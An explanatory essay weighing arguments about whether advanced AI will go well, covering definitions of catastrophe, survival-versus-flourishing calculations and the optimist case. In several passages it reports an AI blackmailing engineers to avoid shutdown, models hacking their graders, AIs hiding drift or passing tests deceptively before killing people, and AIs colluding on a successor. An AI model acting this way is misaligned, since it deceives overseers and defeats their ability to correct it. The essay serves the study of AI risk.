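# How likely advanced AI is to go well, and how fragile a good outcome is

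## What counts as a good outcome, and what makes one fragile

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. People who have studied its likely effects disagree about how it will go for humanity. Some expect it to go well without exceptional foresight. Others think it could go very well if governments and companies manage the transition competently, and others that it will go badly unless several unlikely conditions hold. Another view is that humanity will probably survive and live comfortably but still miss out on most of what it could have had.

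These positions conflict less clearly than they seem to, because the people who hold them do not all mean the same thing by a good outcome. Someone who expects AI to go well may mean only that humanity will survive, while someone who doubts it may also expect survival but have a much higher standard for a good outcome. People also mean different things by "fragile", a common word in the more pessimistic arguments.

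### The basic terms

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes it as "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing it, uses the threshold of outperforming all humans. AI can count as advanced without meeting either standard. The distinction matters because some arguments about AI depend only on a very large workforce of competent machines, while others depend on machines that no group of people could outwit.

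Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its makers or humanity intend, which leaves open whose intentions count. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment written with guidance from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) allow for the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. An AI that faithfully served a dictator would be aligned with the dictator, so successful alignment in this narrow sense could still lead to a terrible future.

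AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control of the world against human wishes. The usual reason for expecting a takeover, given in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), is that AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests may prefer a world they fully control. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes AI gaining power from humans losing it, and asks what would have to be true for the first to lead to the second. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humans can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if there is enough disruption.

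An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) divides such catastrophes into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation continues in a form with little or no value. A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe, though people use different definitions and time limits.

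Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, first considers defining the term as human extinction, but finds this both too broad and too narrow. It is too broad because humanity must die out eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe, so only an early extinction can be the disaster. Extinction also need not be a disaster from an impartial point of view if other intelligent and sentient beings, whether evolved descendants or machines, took humanity's place. The definition is too narrow because it leaves out futures in which people survive but that would be about as bad, such as a nuclear war that reduces the survivors to subsistence for good, or a totalitarian regime that technology makes permanent. Greaves tentatively defines an existential catastrophe as, roughly, an event that destroys a large share of the expected value of humanity's future, where expected value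 is an average over possible futures that gives likelier ones more weight. She allows that a "large share" might be 90% or 50%.

On her account, a takeover is not by definition a catastrophe, because even AI without feelings of its own might create great numbers of beings with good lives. Few people would want to rely on that possibility, but it is a reason to distinguish "takeover" from "catastrophe".

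### From extinction to the best future

Extinction is usually ranked as the worst outcome, although a future full of suffering could be worse. Futures in which people survive but no longer decide what happens to them rank above extinction. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, expects a takeover by misaligned AI to kill a large fraction of humanity but thinks literal extinction unlikely. He calls the topic very speculative and doubts that moderate disagreement about the death toll should change what anyone does. People could also survive but lose control without a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might replace human labour and thought piece by piece in the economy, culture and the state, until voting and consumer choice no longer have much influence. Life in such a world could be wretched or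 quite comfortable.

A better outcome is the future most people would probably describe if asked for a utopia. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, describes one such future and calls it common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little.

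Moorhouse and MacAskill think even this could fall far short. Its people might treat conscious software as property, or never settle more than one solar system when billions more were within reach. So they define two further grades by comparison with the best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A mostly-great future has at least 50% of that future's value, and a near-best future, also called a eutopia, has at least 90%. A reader can accept these grades without accepting their argument that such futures are rare.

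"Going well" can refer to any of these outcomes except extinction and outright misery. Someone who mainly fears extinction may see comfortable survival under AI rule as a narrow escape, or even a success. Most people would surely be content with common-sense utopia, though MacAskill would say it might be a great waste.

### Putting a number on a future

Percentages of value come from comparing gambles. Extinction has a value of 0, and the best feasible future has a value of 1. The value of any other future is the probability *p* at which getting that future for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. For example, a future is worth less than half of the best one if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and extinction would be preferable to it.

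The view that common-sense utopia has under half the value of the best future implies that a coin toss between the best future and human extinction would be better than a guarantee of universal happiness. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view is not intuitively obvious when put this way. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), the collected edition of the essays, adds that preferring the gamble does not imply that anyone should choose it. One can hope for an outcome and still think it very wrong to take large risks on behalf of other people.

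The scale also depends on assumptions from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. Any two prospects must be comparable. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. No outcome may be so good or so bad that a change in the odds could never compensate for it. And mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, must not reverse their order. Many reasonable people reject one of these assumptions. For example, someone might think that a small, deeply traditional society and a vast, inventive one can't be compared, in which case neither society's value could be expressed as a percentage of the other's.

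The zero point is also open to dispute. Greaves notes that some theories of population ethics, the study of how to value populations of different sizes, do not clearly imply that early extinction would be enormously bad, and that views which give strong priority to reducing suffering may not imply that it would be bad at all. People with such views would put the zero point elsewhere, which would change every percentage measured from it.

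### Survival and flourishing

MacAskill uses the scale in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) to compare two ways of improving the long-run future. Let *S* be the chance that humanity gets through this century without a near-total loss of value, and let *F* be the average value of the future if it does. The expected value of the future is then roughly *S* × *F*. For illustration, he supposes that *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, which gives 8% of the value of the best feasible future, or 8 points.

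Removing all the risk to survival, with nothing else changed, raises *S* to 100% and the product to 10 points, a gain of 2. Leaving the risk alone but making every surviving future as good as it could be raises *F* to 100% and the product to 80 points, a gain of 72. On these numbers, perfecting the surviving futures is worth 36 times as much as guaranteeing survival. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk to survival.

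The ratio between the two gains is *S*/(1 − *S*) multiplied by (1 − *F*)/*F*, or 4 × 9 here. It varies greatly with *S* and *F*. The table adds three other pairs of values that Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a technical supplement to the essays, treats as reasonable.

| Chance of survival | Value of surviving futures | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect futures | Ratio |
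|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

In all four rows, survival is more likely than not, and the results depend heavily on that assumption. The two gains are equal when *S* equals *F*, and survival is the larger problem when *S* is lower than *F*. For a pessimist who gives humanity a 20% chance of survival and expects any survivors to reach half of what is possible, certain survival would add 40 points and a perfect future would add 10. The inputs are estimates rather than measurements, and MacAskill describes them as close to his own views. The calculation cannot persuade anyone who starts from very different estimates.

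It also compares the sizes of two problems without considering how much anyone could do about either. Nobody knows how to perfect the future, and MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his position is the doubt about whether work on this would make progress.

A subtler difficulty is that the futures saved by preventing a catastrophe may be worth less than the average future. In the supplement's example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and the future is worth 19 points; if it is badly run, the risk is 38% and the future is worth 1 point. The averages are still 20% and 10 points. But 95% of the catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so a rescued future is worth only 1.9 points on average, and removing all the risk gains about 0.4 points instead of the 2 points found by multiplying the averages. Other considerations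 could point the other way. For example, if a given amount of computing can support far more intelligence than it does today, then takeover is more likely and the futures it would destroy are also more valuable. Forethought thinks the first effect is stronger but grants that this is debatable.

With the same numbers, whether an outcome counts as an "existential catastrophe" depends on the definition. Suppose the world settles permanently at 10 points. If humanity's potential means the best feasible future, most of it has been lost for good, so this is a catastrophe even if everyone alive is delighted. By Greaves's test it is not a catastrophe, because the expected value beforehand was 8 points and settling at 10 is a slight improvement. The supplement avoids this conflict by stipulating that only outcomes within 0.1 percentage points of zero count as non-survival. Because definitions differ,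 two people who agree about what will happen could still report very different figures for p(doom).

### Three meanings of "fragile"

One meaning of "fragile" concerns an AI's goals. Developers cannot write down everything people care about, so they train a system to pursue a proxy, a stand-in for what people want. Bengio and colleagues use the term goal misspecification when an imperfect proxy leads to unintended behaviour. For example, a hospital might train an AI to raise patients' satisfaction scores. While the system is weak, the scores and the patients' health mostly rise together, and staff can correct the occasional lapse. A much more powerful system might raise the scores faster by flattering patients or altering records. Value fragility is the claim that slightly different values lead to very different worlds when a very powerful system pursues them. Whether this is true depends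 on how much error training leaves in the system's values, how much error is compatible with a good outcome, and whether people who notice the error can still do anything about it.

An outcome can also be fragile like a rocket launch, where many steps have to work and a single failure can ruin the whole thing. If ten steps each have a 90% chance of success and are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is about 35%. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance is 90%. This kind of fragility doesn't have to involve an AI's values. Engineers might know exactly how to build a safe system, and the outcome could still be a disaster because one company rushed and skipped the tests.

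Finally, a good state may not last. The supplement has a separate factor for the chance of surviving later centuries given survival in this one, but drops it from the comparison on the assumption that nobody today can affect it. The scenario of Kulveit and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that assumption. A society could begin with well-behaved AI and working democratic institutions, then lose control of them through steps that each look harmless. Lock-in, an early decision or event that fixes the long-run course of the world, could make good arrangements permanent, but it would also preserve mistakes. MacAskill therefore prefers to aim in the near term for a halfway state he calls viatopia, in which the risk of catastrophe is very low and many possible futures remain open. Such a state would have to last long enough for people to think about which future to pursue, without settling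 that question in advance.

Evidence about one kind of fragility often has no bearing on the others. If experiments showed that imperfectly trained systems behave decently even when they are very capable, that would be good evidence against value fragility. But it would leave open whether rival governments can reach agreements, and whether people will still run their own institutions in a hundred years.

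### The odds as things stand and the odds given good governance

"How likely is a good outcome?" can mean how likely it is given how governments and companies will probably behave, or how likely it would be if they behaved well. The answers may be far apart. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 90% with good governance and 10% without it. Someone who thinks good governance is 80% likely should put the overall chance at 74%, while someone who thinks it is 10% likely should put it at 18%. They sound like an optimist and a pessimist about AI, but they disagree only about how likely good governance is.

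Published claims often carry a condition of this kind that is easy to miss. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions reasonable arguments for takeover as the "default" outcome, meaning the outcome without concerted efforts to prevent it. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill likewise ask how many futures would be mostly great if nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best ones. Neither is a forecast of what will happen. A forecaster who expects people to recognize a danger and respond to it will report a lower risk than one who assumes they will carry on as usual.

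The gap between the two conditional figures, 90% and 10% in the example, also probably overstates the benefit of good governance. Societies that manage to govern AI well are likely to have more trust and competence generally, and some of their better prospects would come from that. In her discussion of catastrophes, Greaves distinguishes events that reveal a bad future from events that cause one. If people living under a dictatorship discovered that it was permanent, the discovery would be terrible news, but it would not cause their bad future. A treaty on AI might likewise be excellent news about the world that managed to sign it, but improve that world's prospects less than the news suggests.

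## The case that advanced AI will probably go well

People who think advanced AI will probably go well are usually judging the odds as things stand. They expect companies, customers and governments to treat AI much as they have treated other powerful technologies, and they think this will be enough. They also have a fairly modest standard for a good outcome, which is that people survive, stay in charge and mostly benefit. They say little about whether the future will reach half of its possible value.

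The psychologist Steven Pinker, one of the best known of these optimists, set out his doubts about AI catastrophe in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. He also helped write "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario in which, in one ending, a superintelligence kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined the debate but stood by his claim that most AI catastrophe scenarios are preposterous. Alexander (2026) replied in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, and Pinker (2026) responded at length in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire of the exchange,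 points out that they agree on more policy than their tone suggests, since both think AI is dangerous and should be regulated, and neither wants to ban it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They think people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

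### Intelligence and the desire for power

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker distinguishes intelligence, the ability to achieve goals, from the goals themselves. Humans often combine intelligence with a wish to dominate because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. Engineers who design a machine to solve problems don't need to give it a wish to dominate. Pinker suspects that people who imagine AI as a conqueror are attributing to it the psychology of a certain kind of ambitious man.

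The usual reply is that an AI wouldn't have to enjoy power to seek it. Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, by a blogger who used to expect an AI catastrophe, quotes a reader who gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Even if it places no value on its own existence, it will work out that it can make more paperclips if it survives. The same reasoning applies to money, computing power and freedom from interference. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals can make the same intermediate goals useful. Pessimists agree with Pinker that intelligence and goals are separate, and conclude that a brilliant system could have goals that nobody wants.

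Pinker's distinction shows only that a takeover isn't inevitable, not that it is unlikely. But instrumental convergence doesn't show that a takeover is likely either. A system asked to translate a document gains very little by seizing a data centre first. It would try this only if it cared about results well beyond the task, had no strong objection to the means, and expected to succeed.

The Deep Dish blogger accepts instrumental convergence but denies that language models are agents, because their internal settings are frozen after training and each conversation ends. He says that when Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail engineers who had threatened to shut it down, it was playing a part that researchers had written for it. This defence has become harder to maintain because software teams now hand almost all of their coding to AI agents, and developers have strong commercial reasons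 to make those agents more persistent. One of his readers also objected that an AI acting like a dangerous agent would be just as dangerous whether or not it really had goals. Which goals and habits training produces remains an empirical question.

### Doubts about superintelligence

Pinker also thinks that many pessimists misunderstand intelligence by treating it as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to a machine that knows everything. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Pinker says that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

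Alexander answers that his argument needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent", in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He says GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and at some point the models will pass humans. Progress will eventually level off, but he sees no good reason to expect that to happen just below the human level. By his account, Pinker has doubted further progress since 2019, and later models have repeatedly overcome the limitations Pinker relied on. In 2022 they argued about whether larger models would manage simple sums that GPT-3 got wrong, such as adding one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do them, and an OpenAI model slightly beyond GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

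He also argues that intelligence is general enough to measure. Psychologists have found that rats, primates and birds that are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, as humans do. Similarly, the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in either.

In this exchange, Alexander argues more convincingly than Pinker about whether AI will become more capable. Pinker's point about experiments still holds, because thinking faster doesn't make a clinical trial finish sooner, but this may not give much protection. In a podcast discussion that Deep Dish reproduces, one speaker argued that a person with a computer already has most of the advantages of a very fast machine mind, since both must wait for results from the physical world. Another replied that people still do most of their creative thinking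 in their own heads, at human speed. The blogger, who had doubts about superintelligence himself, sided with the second speaker. A system that has read every book could do a great deal of useful thinking between experiments. An AI also wouldn't need to know everything to take power, only to outdo its opponents.

Narayanan and Kapoor object instead, in *AI as Normal Technology*, that the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent because it conflates capability with power. They argue that humans became powerful mostly by using tools, and that AI is one of those tools. A very capable system has only the power that people give it or fail to keep from it, so safety depends on controlling its access to power. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) thinks the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will come to cover the full range of human abilities, and sees no remaining reason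 to think it won't. Developers can pay people to record themselves doing almost any task and train the next model on the recordings. If AI can also supervise better than people can, the humans who control access may end up approving decisions they don't understand.

Some optimists accept all of this and still expect a good outcome. Gyges collects several of them in *Against Doom & Pause AI*. One essay on the list, "AI is easy to control", argues that even superhuman AI will remain more controllable than humans are, and that each controllable generation can help control the next. The second claim assumes that errors don't build up. If each handover kept control with 99% probability, and the failures were independent, control would survive twenty handovers about 82% of the time. Beren Millidge, whose blog posts make up much of Gyges's list, compares keeping a self-improving AI aligned to steering,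 where small corrections throughout matter more than a perfect start. If someone keeps correcting the errors, they don't multiply. He thinks ordinary research has a good chance of aligning systems like today's language models within ten years. But people can correct a system's drift only if they can detect it, and an AI might conceal it.

### Testing and the market

Pinker finds it odd to imagine that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would put it in charge without testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. Organisations normally give a new system small jobs before important ones. A system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at the small jobs, so organisations wouldn't give it the important ones.

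Commercial pressure helps too. A reader of Deep Dish observes that several alignment problems are also product problems, so much of the work of making AI safe also makes it more appealing to buyers. Customers don't want an assistant that invents facts or learns to pass tests without doing the work. Companies therefore learn of these faults early and lose money if they ignore them.

However, testing catches only the faults that show up before deployment. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its makers can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. A system that passes a million tests could therefore still fail three times per million uses, or 3,000 times in a billion. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns that rare failures can accumulate into a substantial risk at large scale. This is tolerable for most products, because most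 failures are small and the maker can fix them afterwards, but it would not be if one of the failures were a successful attempt to escape human control.

The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in use as in tests. In the "AI 2027" ending that Pinker quotes, the AI waits until everyone believes alignment is solved, provides cures for most diseases, ends poverty, and only then kills people. Such an AI would pass every commercial test because it would understand what the tests were for, and its customers would be very happy with it until the last few months.

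Besides testing, Narayanan and Kapoor list other ways to control a system whose goals might be bad: audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs, and least privilege, the security rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. A hospital's scheduling assistant, for example, couldn't alter prescriptions. These measures make the optimists' case much stronger, since they could work against a system that deceives as well as one that makes mistakes. But they cost money and make systems less convenient to use. An agent is more useful when it has more access, so companies have a commercial incentive to loosen the restrictions that would contain a hidden fault, and customers may not object if the risk falls mostly on other people.

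Events in 2026 give some support to both sides. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used the term "misalignment incident" for a hacking case involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, names the case as one of two events behind a wave of public alarm that September. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid such an incident but didn't prevent it. Still, outsiders investigated, the public paid attention, and the harm fell far short of a catastrophe. Correction works in roughly this way in other industries, though it requires that people are still in charge after each accident. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), an interview about the year's rogue-agent incidents, Kaplan remained unconvinced by the pessimists.

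### How fast AI spreads

Correcting faults also takes time, and Narayanan and Kapoor think there will be plenty. *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. Each stage has its own speed limits. A model might learn to read contracts in a month, but a law firm still has to buy a reliable product, reorganise its work and satisfy its regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. If they are right, people will discover many faults in the technology while relatively few people depend on it. This is their median expectation, and they attach no probabilities to it.

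Software is the hardest test of this view, because AI is especially good at programming and few regulations slow its use. In a September 2026 post, Narayanan says that many companies and teams now have AI write essentially all of their code. These teams release software moderately faster than before, but they still need engineers, and the benefit to users is still unclear. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) explain this by dividing the work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. They say that AI shortens the building stage, but that the other two stages resist automation in ways that better models alone won't overcome.

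Wider economic figures fit the same pattern. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with the pair about AI's dangers, grants that US growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and pay are rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable. In March 2025 New York began asking employers who file layoff notices to disclose whether AI played a part. Willison (2026) discusses the first full year of those notices and finds no support yet for the idea that AI is causing mass unemployment.

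The prediction about jobs has held up well so far, even though AI's abilities have grown much faster than many sceptics expected. It is less clear that slow adoption in the economy makes AI safe, since someone who wants to attack a hospital's computers doesn't have to wait for the hospital to adopt AI. Kapoor and Narayanan concede part of this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They rely on a separate argument for misuse, which concerns whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

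AI companies also don't have to wait for anyone else before using AI in their own research. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, summarises the view that this use of AI will matter most. On this view, AI will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, the resulting feedback loop will quickly produce superintelligence, and the world will change radically soon afterwards. If that happened, a dangerous system could exist before slower adopters, such as law firms, had finished buying the previous system.

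Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, allows for this possibility, defending the framework "unless and until" there is a break with past trends, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors. He doesn't expect recursive self-improvement to come easily, and notes that on Anthropic's own scale of research automation, the highest level still stood at 0%. Even if AI could do every task that someone can specify, he expects people to keep the hard-to-specify work between those tasks. He welcomes this bottleneck because it gives humans regular chances to see what is happening and step in.

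But he also says that a fully closed loop could destroy that balance, and that governments should consider regulating it. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, or if it falls on companies that haven't caused the harm themselves. A limit on self-improving AI would probably do the first and might do the second. If the loop is easier to close than Narayanan thinks, keeping AI a "normal technology" may require a rule that is fairly extraordinary by their standard.

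### Power in many hands

The last argument is that no single AI will be able to take over, because power will remain divided. Rival companies will build AI systems, thousands of organisations will own them, and any system that misbehaved would face other AIs as well as the police, banks and armies. *AI as Normal Technology* describes a world in which people and organisations hold most of the control, and supervising AI becomes a growing part of ordinary jobs.

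The record in cybersecurity is somewhat encouraging. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have been far better than unaided humans at finding software flaws for years, and that anyone can download them. Defenders have benefited more than attackers, partly because they have deeper access to the systems they test. A biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and governments can make each of these harder to get. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer such measures to denying most people access to powerful AI, a policy that could collapse as soon as someone found a cheaper way to train models.

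Gyges is reassured by how much energy and computing power it takes to train a leading model. Perhaps five companies have enough, so there are only about five places to watch, and nobody can build a superintelligence in a basement. Gyges admits that much more efficient algorithms or computers would weaken this argument. It is also in tension with the argument from divided power. If a handful of companies supply everyone, a thousand organisations may be running copies of the same model, which can share the same fault. Wider access would bring more variety but would also let more people misuse AI.

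Different AIs might also cooperate against humans. In "AI 2027", the leading American and Chinese AIs agree to build a joint successor, which kills everyone. The AIs don't need the same goals, as long as each prefers the bargain to continued human control. Such a deal would be difficult, since each side would have to trust the other and hide the plan from people who could reward either one for exposing it. Rivalry between AIs should make a takeover harder, but how much harder depends on how different the systems are and how closely people watch them.

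Divided power also protects people only if the defenders are competent. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended, and they don't expect the transition to be smooth by default. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on the earlier essay, Narayanan says of catastrophic risks that there is work to do "but we're on track". The later essay, however, calls the United States government's efforts to strengthen these defences underwhelming. It recommends ordinary measures, such as funding, early warning and cooperation between agencies, but argues that the government has become bad at ordinary policymaking.

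## The case that a well-governed transition could go very well

If governments have become bad at ordinary policymaking, the prospects for AI depend on how much governing it needs. Some people think the dangers are serious and success is far from assured, but that reasonably competent institutions with some luck could still make the future much better than the present. They expect success to bring greater benefits, and to bring them sooner, than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

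### A century of medicine in a decade

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the possible benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks, ordering materials and directing experiments through a computer. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it could achieve in its first five to ten years.

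Amodei thinks several things would limit advanced AI. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have more ideas than their accelerators can test. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and habits change slowly, and the laws of physics are fixed. Over time, clever researchers can get around some of these limits, for example by inventing a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment.

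In biology, he argues, a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of all progress. Many of them are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. With many more talented researchers, he thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. A few scientists tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Some could have come much sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria use CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. At ten times the usual rate, 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10 years.

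A tenfold increase would be hard to achieve. If half of a project's time goes on experiments that nobody can shorten, even instant thinking would only double its speed. Running projects in parallel helps, because a thousand three-year projects can still finish in three years. Amodei accepts that experiments like these would cause an initial delay, so he doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year. But a thousand projects also need equipment, staff and often patients, so how fast laboratories can expand may matter as much as the number of AI researchers.

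Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work, and a trial does need about four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large. The mRNA vaccines for COVID worked very well and received approval in nine months. However, trials also test for rare harms, which are just as hard to find when a drug is effective. Treatments for ageing would be especially slow to test, unless researchers found reliable biological signs of ageing that they could measure instead of waiting for people to grow old.

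Amodei expects this "compressed 21st century" to bring cures for most mental illness, prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan. He also thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more, noting that cancer death rates have been dropping by about 2% a year. At that rate they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, so his forecast depends on treatments improving faster than the trend he cites. The precedent for longer lives is weaker. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but mostly because fewer children died, which is little evidence about whether old people could live twice as long. Amodei recognises this difference but still gives the trend some weight.

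Results in mathematics so far support Amodei's view. His definition of powerful AI includes proving unsolved theorems, which AI models were doing by late 2026. Proofs don't require cells or patients, so if he is right, mathematics should be among the first fields to benefit. Software is less encouraging. Narayanan found that teams relying on AI for their code release it only moderately faster. If biology goes the same way, AI could do most of the thinking without speeding up medicine tenfold. Amodei assumes that AI will take over nearly everything biologists do, including choosing and directing the experiments, but results in mathematics can't show whether it will.

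He is less confident about institutions. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, but only with a huge effort. His "dream scenario" for developing countries is economic growth of 20% a year. If the population stayed the same, that would raise average income per person from $2,000, roughly the level in sub-Saharan Africa, to about $12,400 in ten years. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, because AI can improve propaganda and surveillance as easily as it can improve medicine.

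### Why abundance could make compromise cheaper

Great wealth could still help with politics indirectly, because people who expect to be rich anyway have less reason to fight over their share. Suppose two groups can either split the gains from AI evenly or fight for all of them, and the loser of a fight ends up with 1 unit of wealth. Suppose also that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them, so going from 1 unit to 2 matters as much as going from 100 to 200. If an even split gives each group 2 units, winning a fight adds one doubling and losing removes one, so a group gains from fighting if its chance of winning is above 50%. If an even split gives each group 128 units, winning still adds one doubling but losing removes seven, so the chance of winning would have to be above 87.5%.

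Eric Drexler, who studies the effects of advanced AI at RAND Europe, suggests in *AI Options, not 'Optimism'* that reducing competition for resources may be necessary for stability, and that this would require people to recognise how much wealth superintelligence could create. They would need to recognise it before the wealth arrives, because a government that doesn't expect it will bargain as though there were little to share.

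The argument works best for things like housing and medical care, where each extra unit is worth less than the last, and less well for status, territory or military strength, where what matters is having more than someone else. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander imagines the American economy growing by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. In ten years, the ratio of America's economy to China's would rise about ninefold. Both countries would be extremely rich, but China would have good reason to be frightened. Abundance makes a bargain easier to reach, but the parties still need some way to limit each other's power.

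### Succeeding without doing everything right

While Amodei describes a world in which everything goes right, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asks in *Success without dignity* (2023) how things could turn out tolerably well when much goes wrong. The title alludes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading pessimist, who had suggested that humanity had so little hope that it should aim to fail with dignity. Karnofsky supposes that the small field studying AI catastrophe stops growing and has no very surprising insights. He thinks danger is likely by default, but that even in this scenario there is a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover.

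In Karnofsky's account, developers first have to build a safe AI that is roughly as capable as a person. They train it on a great deal of text and then reinforce the behaviour that people approve of. He thinks this could work without any breakthrough. A model that has learned from so much human writing may already have the concept of doing what its supervisor hopes for, and a little reinforcement may be enough to make it do so. Fooling the supervisor may be too hard for a system with only human-level ability if someone audits its work. If people judge each step as well as the final result, the system also has fewer chances to gain by deception.

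Some of this is now out of date. Karnofsky was writing about models with "tiny amounts of reinforcement learning", and he guessed, correctly, that developers would come to rely more on rewarding results. *AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, cites a real training run at OpenAI in which models hacked the grading system to get higher scores. Karnofsky had feared this kind of failure, but researchers caught it partly through the fairly simple check of looking at the models' reasoning, where the models had written "let's hack".

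He suggests other checks that would need luck but no great insight. Developers could train "watchdog" AIs to argue that other AIs are dangerous, and people could investigate a random sample of the arguments. Companies could try hard to provoke bad behaviour and train it away, if only to avoid lawsuits. They might also train models on their own internal states to discourage dishonesty. That could teach a model to disguise those states, but he thinks a system at about the human level might not be able to do so.

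Having a safe system doesn't stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. Karnofsky calls this the deployment problem and describes several possible solutions. Safe AIs might discover a cheap alignment method that everyone adopts. They might demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict monitoring, or repair software so thoroughly that even very capable systems can't break out. In each case, aligned AIs would outnumber misaligned ones, and people could use that advantage to keep dangerous systems rare. A single decisive result could be enough, so the safe AIs wouldn't have to keep up with more dangerous research forever.

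Karnofsky considers three main objections. AI might quickly pass the human level before anyone has aligned helpers, human-level ability might be hard to get without dangerous ambitions, or a few misaligned systems might be able to do enormous damage even when heavily outnumbered. He puts each at below 50%, but together they could still make success unlikely. If each had a 40% chance of being right, they were independent, and any one of them ruled out success, all three would be wrong only about 22% of the time. The chance of success could be higher than that because the objections overlap and none of them guarantees failure. This is still compatible with his modest estimate of "better than 10%".

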